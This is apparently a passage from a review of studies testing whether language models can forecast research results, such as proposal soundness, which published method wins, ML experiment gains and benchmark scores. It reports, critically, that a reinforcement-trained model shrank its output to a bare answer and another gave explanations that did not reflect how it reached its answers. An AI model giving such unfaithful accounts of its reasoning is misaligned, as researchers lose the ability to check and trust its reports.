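The models' judgments depend on the content of the plans. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler faults are harder for models to catch, and they sometimes approve a proposal even after identifying one. One proposal was to train a speech system on both audio and video but run it on only one of them, partly to save computing. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan did not measure how much computing the system used, but still rated the proposal as sound.

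The conference reviewers had seen the finished papers, so a proposal could be labeled "unsound" because of results that the models never saw. To check whether this affected the findings, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text as the models. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that were unsound by the researchers' labels, almost the same as the 65.3% by the reviewers' labels for the same 327.

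These judgements also allow a rough comparison between the models and people, which Ho and colleagues do not make. Their percentages imply that the 12 researchers rejected about 191 of the 208 proposals that the conference reviewers found unsound, and approved about 69 of the 119 that the reviewers found sound. That is a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with 59% for the average model and 69% for the best one under the standard prompt. The researchers therefore agreed with the reviewers more than the models did, but they too rejected more than four in ten of the sound proposals.

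### Agreement and being right

Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements between experts in the recorded TASTE discussions by main cause. In 23%, the experts had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

An experiment could settle many of the disagreements about facts, but not how to weigh novelty against tractability. A preference label reflects judgements about both facts and priorities, so a wrong answer on TASTE may mean that the model has misjudged a technique, or only that its priorities differ from the researchers'.

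Researchers can also agree on the facts and be wrong. The ten researchers came from two neighbouring organisations, and people who read the same papers may overrate the same techniques. A second researcher from the same community would then confirm the error, and a model that had learned their preferences perfectly would repeat it. Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the preferences can't be checked against results, and experts are often poor at predicting results. A model that closely matches the experts' judgements could still save researchers time by giving the first opinion a colleague would give, but it would be less useful for finding a good idea that most colleagues would turn down.

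## Predicting which published method performed better

Published papers contain the results of many thousands of experiments, and a paper that proposes a method usually compares it with earlier ones. Its results tables can therefore show which method performed better without anyone running a new experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and four colleagues, uses such tables to test and train language models. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two methods in about 51% of pairs before fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) and in 77.0% after. But researchers who publish a comparison usually want one side to win, which affects what a model can learn from their results.

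### Pairs from conference papers

The pairs come from ten conferences in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each paper and extracted the research goal, the methods compared and their scores. It then summarised each method, with instructions to leave out results. Papers explain their own method in detail but often describe competing methods briefly and sometimes unfairly. The researchers therefore downloaded the paper that introduced each competing method and based the summary on that. They dropped competing methods whose original paper they couldn't find.

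Both methods in a pair come from the same paper's experiments, because different papers may prepare their data differently or use different settings. The label is the method that wins on more benchmarks. The researchers removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. For example, one pair compares how often two jailbreaking methods, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety training, succeed on three benchmarks.

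Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one method published after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's stated knowledge cutoff. The 6,000 training pairs are older. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common error was a reversed score. For example, a high jailbreak success rate is good in a paper on attacks but bad in a paper on defences. Other students then rechecked 400 random pairs in each of four rounds, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Nobody checked the training pairs, which probably contain more errors.

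### Training on results alone

Before it predicts, the system searches for related papers published before June 2024. The search agent writes a query, fetches 15 papers, summarises each with the query in mind and discards the irrelevant ones. It then decides whether to search again. A new method has no literature of its own, so the agent looks for papers on similar ideas and on the method's components.

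Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 predicted much more accurately when given summaries of full papers. It scored 53.0% on 600 of the test pairs with these summaries, compared with 42.0% with no papers and 38.8% with abstracts. The researchers found that abstracts made the model favour older methods.

Each fine-tuning example gave GPT-4.1 the goal, the two summaries and the retrieved papers, followed by only the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised its score on the full test from 51.4% to 77.0%, while the same training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 45.0% to only 53.7%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and has more recent knowledge, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge ends in September 2021. They also take GPT-3.5 Turbo's small gain as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut. That is less convincing, because some shortcuts, such as picking the newer method,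 require recent knowledge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may be unable to tell which of two methods from 2023 and 2024 is newer.

Training the model to reason before answering lowered its score. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write several lines of reasoning for each training pair, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on one of them. The model scored 48.0% when they picked that one at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it. Filtering by the answer probably kept many poor arguments, because a model that is often wrong will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

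### What counts as guessing

According to the paper, models without fine-tuning, including OpenAI's o3, do no better than random guessing. The scores do not establish this, because under order-swapped scoring an uninformed judge reaches 50% only if it always picks the same method in both orders.

Suppose GPT-4.1 chose the same method in both orders for 80% of the pairs. A score of 51.4% would mean it was right on 64% of those pairs, well above chance, and its ordinary accuracy would be about 61%. Without knowing how often the model changed its answer, we can't tell whether it had no ability or moderate ability before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have raised the score partly by making the answers more consistent.

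The lower scores on the 600 pairs support the same conclusion. A judge who tossed one coin per pair and kept to the result would score 50% on average, with a standard error of two points. GPT-4.1's 42.0% is too low to be explained this way, so it must have changed its answers fairly often, preferred the losing methods, or both.

### The comparison with 25 experts

Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 of the test pairs. About two thirds of them had published on their topic, and the group spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of each five-person group was right on 22 pairs in total (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), which the paper describes as a large margin.

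A lead of seven pairs is weak evidence. Since the experts and the system judged the same pairs, the comparison depends on the pairs that only one side got right. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect about 23 such pairs, 15 that only the system got right and eight that only the experts did. Flipping a fair coin 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The lead would be significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the system had missed at most one pair that the experts got right.

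The experts also showed little sign of skill on these pairs. Individual experts agreed with the majority on their topic 75.1% of the time, which the paper compares to the agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The paper also gives a "ceiling" of 60.0%, or 27 pairs, by choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins independently would also average 69%.

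One possible reason is that the pairs were unusually hard. The paper's introduction calls them a challenging subset, and the system scored 12.6 points lower on them than on the whole test. The experts also had no practice, whereas the system had seen 6,000 answers and could learn which kinds of method tend to win in published papers. Experts who had studied a few hundred answers might have improved too. But the scoring was stricter for the system, which had to pick the right method whichever came first to score a point, while the experts answered once per pair. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning can bring a model at least to the level of unpractised experts, but it can't show how much better the model is.

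### Comparisons from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its labels from leaderboards on the website Papers with Code, shortly before the site closed. Leaderboards are public tables that rank methods by their score on a benchmark. Most entries on a leaderboard come from different papers, so both methods in a pair usually had someone trying to make them succeed. This reduces the problem of neglected rivals, but it brings back a problem that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues avoided, that a method may win because its developers used a larger model or more data.

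The dataset has 10,619 training pairs and 869 test pairs. To compare gaps across leaderboards, Mule and colleagues scaled each leaderboard's scores from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, then measured the gap between two methods in standard deviations. They kept pairs about one, two or three standard deviations apart and called them hard, medium and easy. If a leaderboard's standard deviation is 0.2, methods that score 0.5 and 0.7 form a hard pair, but methods that score 0.5 and 0.55 are too close to include. Like TASTE, this test therefore leaves out pairs of methods with similar scores.

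The table gives order-swapped scores. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are open models with eight billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The last column gives scores from a separate test on 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, with results from 2024 or later.

| Model | Hard | Medium | Easy | All | Other fields |
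|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 18.4% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on results | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.6% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on results | 53.6% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% | 46.0% |

Training on bare results raised the small Qwen model's score from 20.1% to 77.1%, 16 points above GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. Before training, Qwen often chose by position, which order-swapped scoring penalises, so its starting score doesn't show that it judged methods worse than a random guesser would. After training, the Qwen models chose the same method in both orders for more than 85% of the pairs, so some of the improvement comes from ignoring the order rather than from judging research better.

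The 77.1% also doesn't measure how well the model predicts the results of later research. Mule and colleagues split the methods on each leaderboard at random within each period, so the training and test pairs come from the same leaderboards and years. For example, before the model judged two new methods from 2020, it had been trained on comparisons of other 2020 methods on the same benchmark.

In other fields, the trained Qwen models did about as well as GPT-5, and no version reached 50%. If they were still consistent on 85% of the pairs, a score of 48.4% would mean they were right on 57% of those. This test covers a different field and period and includes close pairs, so we can't tell which change caused most of the fall. Mule and colleagues looked separately at the 52 pairs from 2025, which the models are least likely to remember. The version trained to explain was right on 30 of them and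 GPT-5 on 25, a difference too small to mean much.

The results on a test set of 1,750 pairs shared by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues are better evidence of transfer. The best Qwen model scored 67.5% without training on any pairs of that kind, and the one trained only on results scored 63.4%. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0%, so training on pairs from the same source still seems to add about ten points, although the two tests differ slightly in size and the models differ a lot.

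### The advantage of newer methods

Methods improve over time, so the newer of two methods is usually the better one. In the test by Mule and colleagues, the newer method won in 482 pairs and the older one in 185, and both methods dated from the same year in the other 202. A judge that always picked the newer method and guessed at random on same-year pairs would average 67% accuracy, six points above GPT-5 and ten below the best Qwen model.

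The summaries contain no dates, but a model can often guess them. For example, a method that adapts a large pretrained model is probably more recent than one that trains a small network from scratch. The Qwen model trained on results was right on 84.9% of the pairs in which the newer method won, 69.7% of those in which the older one won, and 65.4% of those in which both methods came from the same year. It does more than pick the newer method, or it would have failed on most of the pairs that the older method won. But a laboratory chooses between ideas that it could try today, so the 65.4% on same-year pairs is probably the most relevant figure.

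GPT-5 is no more accurate when the gap in performance between two methods is large than when it is small, although a large gap should be easier to predict. The trained Qwen models are more accurate when the gap is large.

### Explanations that don't explain

Mule and colleagues also wanted a model that explains its predictions, so that researchers have reasons to check. Training it to imitate good explanations was not enough. Qwen remained at 25.5% after training on GPT-5's reasoning, even though they kept only reasoning that had led to the right answer. Training on 170 explanations taken from the papers reached 37.5%.

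They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at each pair and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. This raised the scores to between 69% and 73%. The highest score came from a version that received no example explanations first, but it stopped explaining its answers partway through training. Its output shrank to nine tokens (short pieces of text), just enough for the required format and an answer. Another version often justified its choice on the grounds that one idea was more recent, although it had no dates.

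The version in the table produced coherent explanations, but it scored nearly six points lower than the model that gave none. The accuracy of the predictions therefore doesn't come from the explanations. A researcher who reads an explanation can't be sure it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Predicting a benchmark score

A team planning a new benchmark would like to know whether it will be too easy for current models. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had models predict the score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o from a description of a benchmark and how it was run. They collected 2,290 of these scores from published papers and removed names and numbers from the descriptions.

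On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Always predicting the average score would be off by 21.4 and 23.0 points. With an error of about 15 points, GPT-5 can't tell whether a benchmark will come out at 60% or 75%. The 2025 papers appeared after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, so the similar errors for both periods suggest that its accuracy did not come mainly from memory.

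Park and colleagues tested this further on 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. With web search, GPT-5 was off by 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the average. In the main test, GPT-5's built-in search tool made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so Park and colleagues replaced it with a tool that excluded those papers. The error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points.

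GPT-5 was better at ranking. Park and colleagues paired results that shared a paper, dataset, model and prompting method but came from different parts of the benchmark. GPT-5 ordered these pairs correctly much more often than chance, and more often when the scores were further apart. It beat Qwen3-32B by nearly 20 percentage points on ranking, although their average errors differed by only four or five points. Forecasts that are all 15 points too high still give the right order, which is enough to decide which version of a benchmark to build first.

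Seven doctoral students each made 20 predictions from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average score on those items every time. GPT-5 did better than the students, but Park and colleagues describe this as a pilot, not a general comparison with experts.

Of the 100 largest prediction errors, 34% came from staying too close to the score expected from guessing, and 32% from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning. Park and colleagues also changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions. GPT-5 always predicted lower scores when there were more options, with an average drop of 15.6 points from the fewest options to the most. This is sensible, but nobody ran the altered benchmarks to see whether scores would fall that far. These forecasts also inform only part of the decision to build a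 benchmark, since a hard benchmark may not be worth building.

### Publication bias in the labels

The invented team that sorts its textbooks from easiest to hardest has spent months adjusting the sorting. It tests the rival method, which removes mistakes, only once and with standard settings. Sorting scores 61 points and the rival 58, so the paper's table shows sorting as the better method. The rival might have scored 62 if the team had adjusted it as carefully. If sorting had lost, the team might not have written the paper.

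Both problems are common. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field publishes almost only positive results. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations from physics, such as those for fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. The review also concludes that weak baselines (poorly chosen or poorly tuned comparison methods) make the results look better than they are. It covers a single subfield, so the share of abstracts with only positive results may differ at the conferences that supplied the pairs here.

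Weak baselines make some of the labels wrong. Unpublished failures skew the data even if all the remaining labels are right, because new methods win far more often in the data than they do in laboratories. A model trained on such pairs learns to predict that new methods will win. This helps it predict published results but makes it misleading for a team deciding whether its own new idea will beat the standard method.

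*Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that systems for summarising literature can omit negative findings and make mixed evidence look more consistent than it is. A search agent that relies on summaries may therefore find even fewer failures than the papers report.

### What the controls rule out

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned model relied on shortcuts. Its accuracy differed little between test pairs where the newer method won, pairs where the older one won and pairs where both appeared within three months of each other. The model therefore can't simply be picking the newer method, which in most of these papers is probably the authors' own. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method's summary also had little effect, but the model did slightly favour longer summaries.

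The researchers then had a language model compare the methods that the system preferred with those it rejected and propose further shortcuts. It produced 289 testable features, such as a more specialised design or more advanced mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs in which the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% on the others. A system relying on one feature alone would score close to 100% on the first group and close to 0% on the second. For 34 features, accuracy on the second group was below 62%, the researchers' threshold for concern. These features mostly reflected a preference for complex or specialised methods. For one of them, a focus on specific domains or tasks, accuracy was 80.6% when the feature favoured the winner and 62.0% when it did not.

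These tests make it unlikely that the model relies on a single crude shortcut. But each test examines only one feature, so the model could still combine several weak ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out reliance on irrelevant features. More importantly, every test counts the published winner as the right answer, so a model would pass them all if it had learned which methods their inventors tend to report as successful. The date split prevents the model from remembering results, but it doesn't make the published comparisons fairer.

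Researchers could measure the effect of missing failures by comparing fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes this for medicine, where trial registries list studies whether or not anyone publishes the results. Larger model errors in areas with more publication bias would be evidence that the bias causes the errors. Machine learning has no comparable record of planned experiments.

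### The 33 unpublished pairs

The best check in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* uses 35 projects from the Stanford execution trial. None of them was public, so the model could not have seen the results. The researchers who ran the experiments had not invented the methods, so they had less reason to favour them. Each pair compares a new method with its baseline. Removing ties left 33 pairs.

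The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Two standard errors are about 17 points, so its true accuracy could be from 47% to 80%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. If 21 of the new methods lost to their baselines, always predicting failure would also have scored 63.6%, but the paper doesn't report how many lost.

All 33 pairs concern prompting, and collecting several hundred more would be expensive. Comparisons are cheaper to collect from experiments that a computer can run automatically. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) has 18,438 comparisons between machine learning solutions. Two models without special training scored 58.8% and 61.5% on them, compared with 50% for guessing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also checks predictions against recorded experiments rather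 than results that authors chose to publish.

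## Predicting the results of new machine learning experiments

A laboratory's log lists all its experiments, including the failures. Suppose the team that sorts its textbooks tried forty changes to its training, and five raised the arithmetic score. The paper would describe only those five, but a model tested on the log has to predict which five of the forty worked. This avoids the main weakness of the published comparisons that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used, and a model is unlikely to have memorised unpublished results. Logs are still selective, because they contain only experiments that somebody thought worth running. They also tend to record one run of each experiment, so a small gain may be luck.

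### Research world models

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, use the term "research world model" for a model that predicts the result of a change to a machine learning system before anyone tries it. They tested the idea on records of 2,653 of their own experiments, which took 171,862 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The records come from nine environments, each a starting system with fixed data, budget and scoring method. Each experiment changes something in that system. Six environments involve pretraining, a language model's first and longest stage of training, two involve later training in mathematics and coding, and one involves making a finished model answer faster.

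The predictor is Claude Opus 5, without fine-tuning. It sees a description of the environment, the starting system's results and the proposed change, written as code or settings. In some tests it also sees records of earlier experiments and their gains. It can't search the web or run anything, and it answers with one number, its median estimate of the gain. (The experiments are other people's designs, unlike in rTaste, where agents forecast their own.)

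Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the experiments matches the real one. We rank the experiments by predicted gain and by measured gain, and call the difference between an experiment's two ranks *d*. Without ties, the correlation for *n* experiments is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). If a model ranks five experiments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their true ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the two ranks differ by 1 for four of the experiments, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Random rankings average 0, and a fully reversed ranking scores −1.

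Wang and colleagues tested predictions within five of the environments. They gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. One predicts the median gain of the most similar past experiments, and the other fits a linear formula to features of the changes. The last column shows the better of the two results.

| Environment | Earlier records | Claude without records | Claude with records | Simple method with records |
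|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo3 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Coding training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Faster answers | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The records raised Claude's average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. In four of the five environments, a simple method with the records did better than Claude without them, so a lot of the useful knowledge is specific to the environment. But Claude predicted results better than either simple method when given the same records.

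Changing the model mattered less than adding records. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in the OLMo3 environment, where correlations ran from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest one without. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest added only 0.04, while adding records at the lowest setting added 0.28. This comparison covers the environment where Claude's predictions were best, and 320 records were available there. In the coding environment, which had 34 records, adding them raised the correlation by only 0.14.

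### Choosing under a fixed budget

A research team mostly needs to know which few experiments to run. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model pick three of 16 candidates and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. In the OLMo3 environment, scores are in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The average shortfall was 0.0132 for random picks, 0.0028 for Claude alone and 0.0007 for Claude with records. Claude alone accounted for most of the improvement over random picks. Adding the records reduced the shortfall by a further 0.0021, which is less than half the standard deviation between repeats of the same training run (about 0.0054).

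They then simulated an eight-round automated search in the same environment. In each round, the model chose three of 16 new candidates to "run" by looking up their recorded results, which it could use in later rounds. After 24 choices, the best gain was 15.8% larger on average when the model started with 244 records from the same environment, and 11.6% larger when it started with 244 records from four other environments.

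The first of these figures leaves out the experiments needed to build the records, which were ten times as many as the search used. It applies to a laboratory that has already run such experiments and kept the results. The second figure is more useful for a new project, though both come from five simulated searches that drew on the same 231 experiments. Using predictions to score 16 candidates costs about $6, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment.

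### What an imperfect ranker is worth

A ranker that is only slightly better than chance can be valuable when candidates are easy to generate and experiments take a lot of time or compute. Suppose a team has 16 possible changes and can run three, and the gains are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If the team picks at random, the best of its three runs gains 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.77 for the best of all 16.

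Suppose the team has a ranker whose scores mix the true gains with random noise, and let *ρ* be the correlation between scores and gains. The ranker's pairwise accuracy is ½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π, so an accuracy of 60% means a correlation of 0.31. The top three of 16 scores average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the gains of those three changes average 0.31 × 1.35, or 0.42 points, compared with zero for random picks. The best of the three is about 0.81 points better than their average, so the team can expect a best gain of about 1.23 points. The table shows the results for other rankers.

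| Pairwise accuracy | Expected best gain from three runs | Random runs needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 55% | 1.05 | about 4 |
| 60% | 1.23 | 5 or 6 |
| 75% | 1.62 | about 12 |
| 100% | 1.77 | 16 |

Even a ranker that gets 40% of pairs wrong raises the expected best gain by about 45%, as much as two or three extra random runs would.

Adding more candidates is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the highest score in a group rises very slowly as the group grows. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a similar model in which the judge picks a single winner. In this model, a judge with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge with 79.4% accuracy does with eight.

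These calculations assume that the ranker's errors are random. A ranker that always overrates complicated methods, for example, might fill all three places with them.

### Choosing between candidate programs

The two accuracies in that comparison come from real tests on the program pairs in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. Each pair is two complete programs that agents wrote for the same task, such as sorting images or grading answers, and the label records which one got the better test score. A language model reads both programs and a written report on the data.

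A fair standard for DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 61.5% is how often a team would be right if it ran the programs. Running a program gives the team a validation score, measured on data it has set aside, and the program with the better validation score had the better test score only 72.2% of the time. The model therefore gains about half as much over guessing as the team would from hours of computing.

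On a subset of the pairs, adding the report on the data to the task and the code raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%, while adding a report on the wrong data gave 56.8%. When the model had to find the best of five programs, it succeeded 31.1% of the time. The paper treats this as a failure to scale, but the model seems to be about as skilled at this harder task, since the success rate from guessing also falls from 50% to 20% and the rank correlation hardly changes (0.24 for pairs and 0.22 for lists of five).

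The researchers built this judge into ForeAgent, an extension of the agent AIDE. ForeAgent writes ten candidates at a time and runs only the one the judge selects. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best performance in a sixth of the time AIDE took, and its final results were 6% better.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with nine billion parameters on 5,000 of the pairs, which raised its accuracy on 12,438 others from 54.5% to 79.4%. This is higher than the 72.2% from validation scores, even though the model didn't run the programs. A likely reason is that the dataset contains only 895 programs, so each one appears about 11 times in the training pairs on average, and the model can learn which programs usually win. Its accuracy was 71.5% on pairs in which it had seen neither program.

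Three agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster when this model replaced most program runs. Two of them kept nearly the same scores, and ForeAgent's score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. But a selector with 56% accuracy lowered the final scores of all three agents. Even 55% accuracy helps in the worked example, where the team still measures the three changes it picks. In two of these agents, predictions replaced measurements until the final program, so an early mistake could misdirect the rest of the search. In ForeAgent, the selector replaced a judge that was probably better.

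A prediction can also help an agent fix a program. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on records of 497,056 programs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and its validation score. They kept the failed runs because a model trained only on successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs, where warnings are most useful. The predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for a much larger model without this training. An agent that used the predictions to compare four candidates at each step scored up to 22.1% higher on average than one without them.

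### AI Research Preference Models

Preference models are usually trained on many comparisons, but those in *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) are ordinary language models with no further training. An automatic procedure tried different instructions for them, which raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.0% on 990 pairs, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

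At each step, a research agent writes 15 possible changes to its best program so far, each with a plan and code. The preference model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, with earlier programs and their scores for reference, and the agent runs only the winner. In a second version, another agent first gets five minutes to try out the candidates on a small scale, for example with less data or shorter training. (The instructions tell it that it has 45 minutes, because it otherwise tended to stop too early.)

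Foster and colleagues tested both versions on 20 machine learning tasks, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one chip for each attempt. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chooses | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Preference model | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Preference model with small trials | 0.729 | 15.5 |
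| Running all 15, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 | – |

The preference models therefore save more than a third of the running time needed for the same score. The version with small trials gets 70% of the improvement that running every candidate would bring. The evidence that either version beats random choice is only just significant. On a randomly chosen task, a randomly chosen attempt with a preference model beats one without it about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start barely above 50%. The running time also excludes the preference model's own inference time. Including it lowers the first version's score from 0.711 to 0.708.

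Running small trials improved accuracy more than using a better judge did. The test used 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches, and the correct choice in each pair was the program whose later versions reached the higher score. It therefore measures the ability to choose a promising direction, not just the better program today. GPT-5 was right on 64.7% of pairs by reading alone, and a combination of three leading models reached 69.4%. Five minutes of trials brought accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours to 84.0%. The test is slightly biased because the earlier searches gave more attempts to programs that started well.

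### Training recipes on invented data

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which way of training a small neural network works best. Each of its 500 questions describes an invented dataset, such as points on two spirals, and three training recipes. A recipe combines an architecture (the network's structure) with an optimizer (the rule that adjusts its weights during training). The right answer is the recipe with the lowest error on new data. To exclude close calls, the researchers ran each recipe ten times and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of the other two.

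Ten machine learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51.0%, and the best scored 66.0%. The table compares the best researcher with some of the models. "Mixed" questions vary both the architecture and the optimizer.

| Who answered | Optimizer questions | Architecture questions | Mixed questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best researcher | 75% | 64% | 58% | 66.0% |
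| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 61% | 81% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 58% | 85% | 76.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 38% | 77% | 66.2% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33.3% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are worse than people at judging architectures. The 64% is the score of one person, the best of ten, who answered 22 architecture questions, and its standard error is about ten points. This is weak evidence that any researcher is better than Opus 5 on these questions, though the score is well above GPT-6 Astra's. The models are clearly much better at judging optimizers than architectures.

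Many of the optimizer questions may need little more than arithmetic. Training lasts at most 2,048 steps, and the optimizer that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable tends to win. A linear formula based on 87 features of the recipes and datasets scored 74.2%, close to the best models' scores, although it had the advantage of being fitted to questions of the same kind.

The models' predictions also depended little on the dataset. Ren and colleagues built 52 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair had the same three recipes but different datasets and different right answers. The four models they tested changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of the pairs, and their accuracy was between 46% and 50%. Someone who ignored the dataset could score up to 50%.

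Showing the models ten solved questions did not reliably help, whereas records had a large effect in the research world models. This may be because those records all concern changes to the same starting system, while every question here has a new dataset. General rules were more useful, at least for a weak model. Opus 5 wrote rules while solving other questions, and the researchers tracked which ones led to right answers. Adding the 20 best rules to GPT-4o's instructions raised its score from 53.2% to 67.6%, but the rules gave Opus 5 no lasting improvement.

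### Unfamiliar environments

Some of the skill carries over to new environments, but the evidence comes mostly from similar ones. Wang and colleagues had Claude predict results in each of five pretraining environments using 244 records from the other four. They removed the experiments Claude had to predict, and near-copies of them, from those records. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. The improvement was statistically clear in three environments and uncertain in the other two. All five environments train small language models and score them on the same ten tasks, and two use models from the same family.

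The simple statistical methods had done well with records from the same environment, but with records only from other environments, they did worse than Claude did with no records. For example, the optimizer Muon had improved results in most of the other environments, so the method based on similar experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve results in an environment called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's starting system already used Muon, and the variant made results worse by 0.036. Claude, without seeing any records, predicted that the variant would make them worse by 0.035.

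It is still unclear whether the fine-tuned models transfer to new tasks. Lee and colleagues trained on all 26 tasks they tested, and Ko and colleagues also trained and tested on the same tasks. Knowing the task can be a large advantage. A baseline that copied a typical validation score from the task's training records was within 5% of the true score for 55.2% of programs, compared with 18.6% for the best model without fine-tuning. This baseline would not work on a new task because it needs training records from that task.

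Models without fine-tuning have less task-specific training to transfer. Foster and colleagues developed their instructions on image, video and audio tasks, but the preference models also helped on text and tables. ForeAgent also improved on two tasks outside the collection of program pairs, but its judge wasn't trained on that collection, so the improvement is little evidence of transfer. None of these studies tests whether knowledge from small training runs predicts the results of very large ones, where a wrong choice costs the most.

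## Predicting results in neuroscience and social science

Good forecasts could save a lot of work when experiments need brain scans, laboratory animals or thousands of survey participants. Researchers have tested whether language models can recognise the true result of a neuroscience study, and whether they can estimate how much a social science intervention changes people's answers or behaviour. The main results are from 2024 and come from models that are now obsolete, but one study of economics experiments uses models from 2026.

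### Recognising a true abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt et al., 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a different result but the same background and methods. The task is to pick the original. The altered version could reverse a finding, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", or swap the roles of two brain regions. The neuroscientist also had to change any later mention of the result, such as "this decrease", to match.

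Luo and colleagues inferred a model's choice from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, rather than from a written answer. They gave the model each version separately and counted the one with the lower perplexity as its choice. Order-swapped scoring is unnecessary because the model never processes the two versions together. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For *t* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(−1/*t*). If a sentence has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. Changing the last token to one with a probability of 1/16 raises the perplexity to 4.

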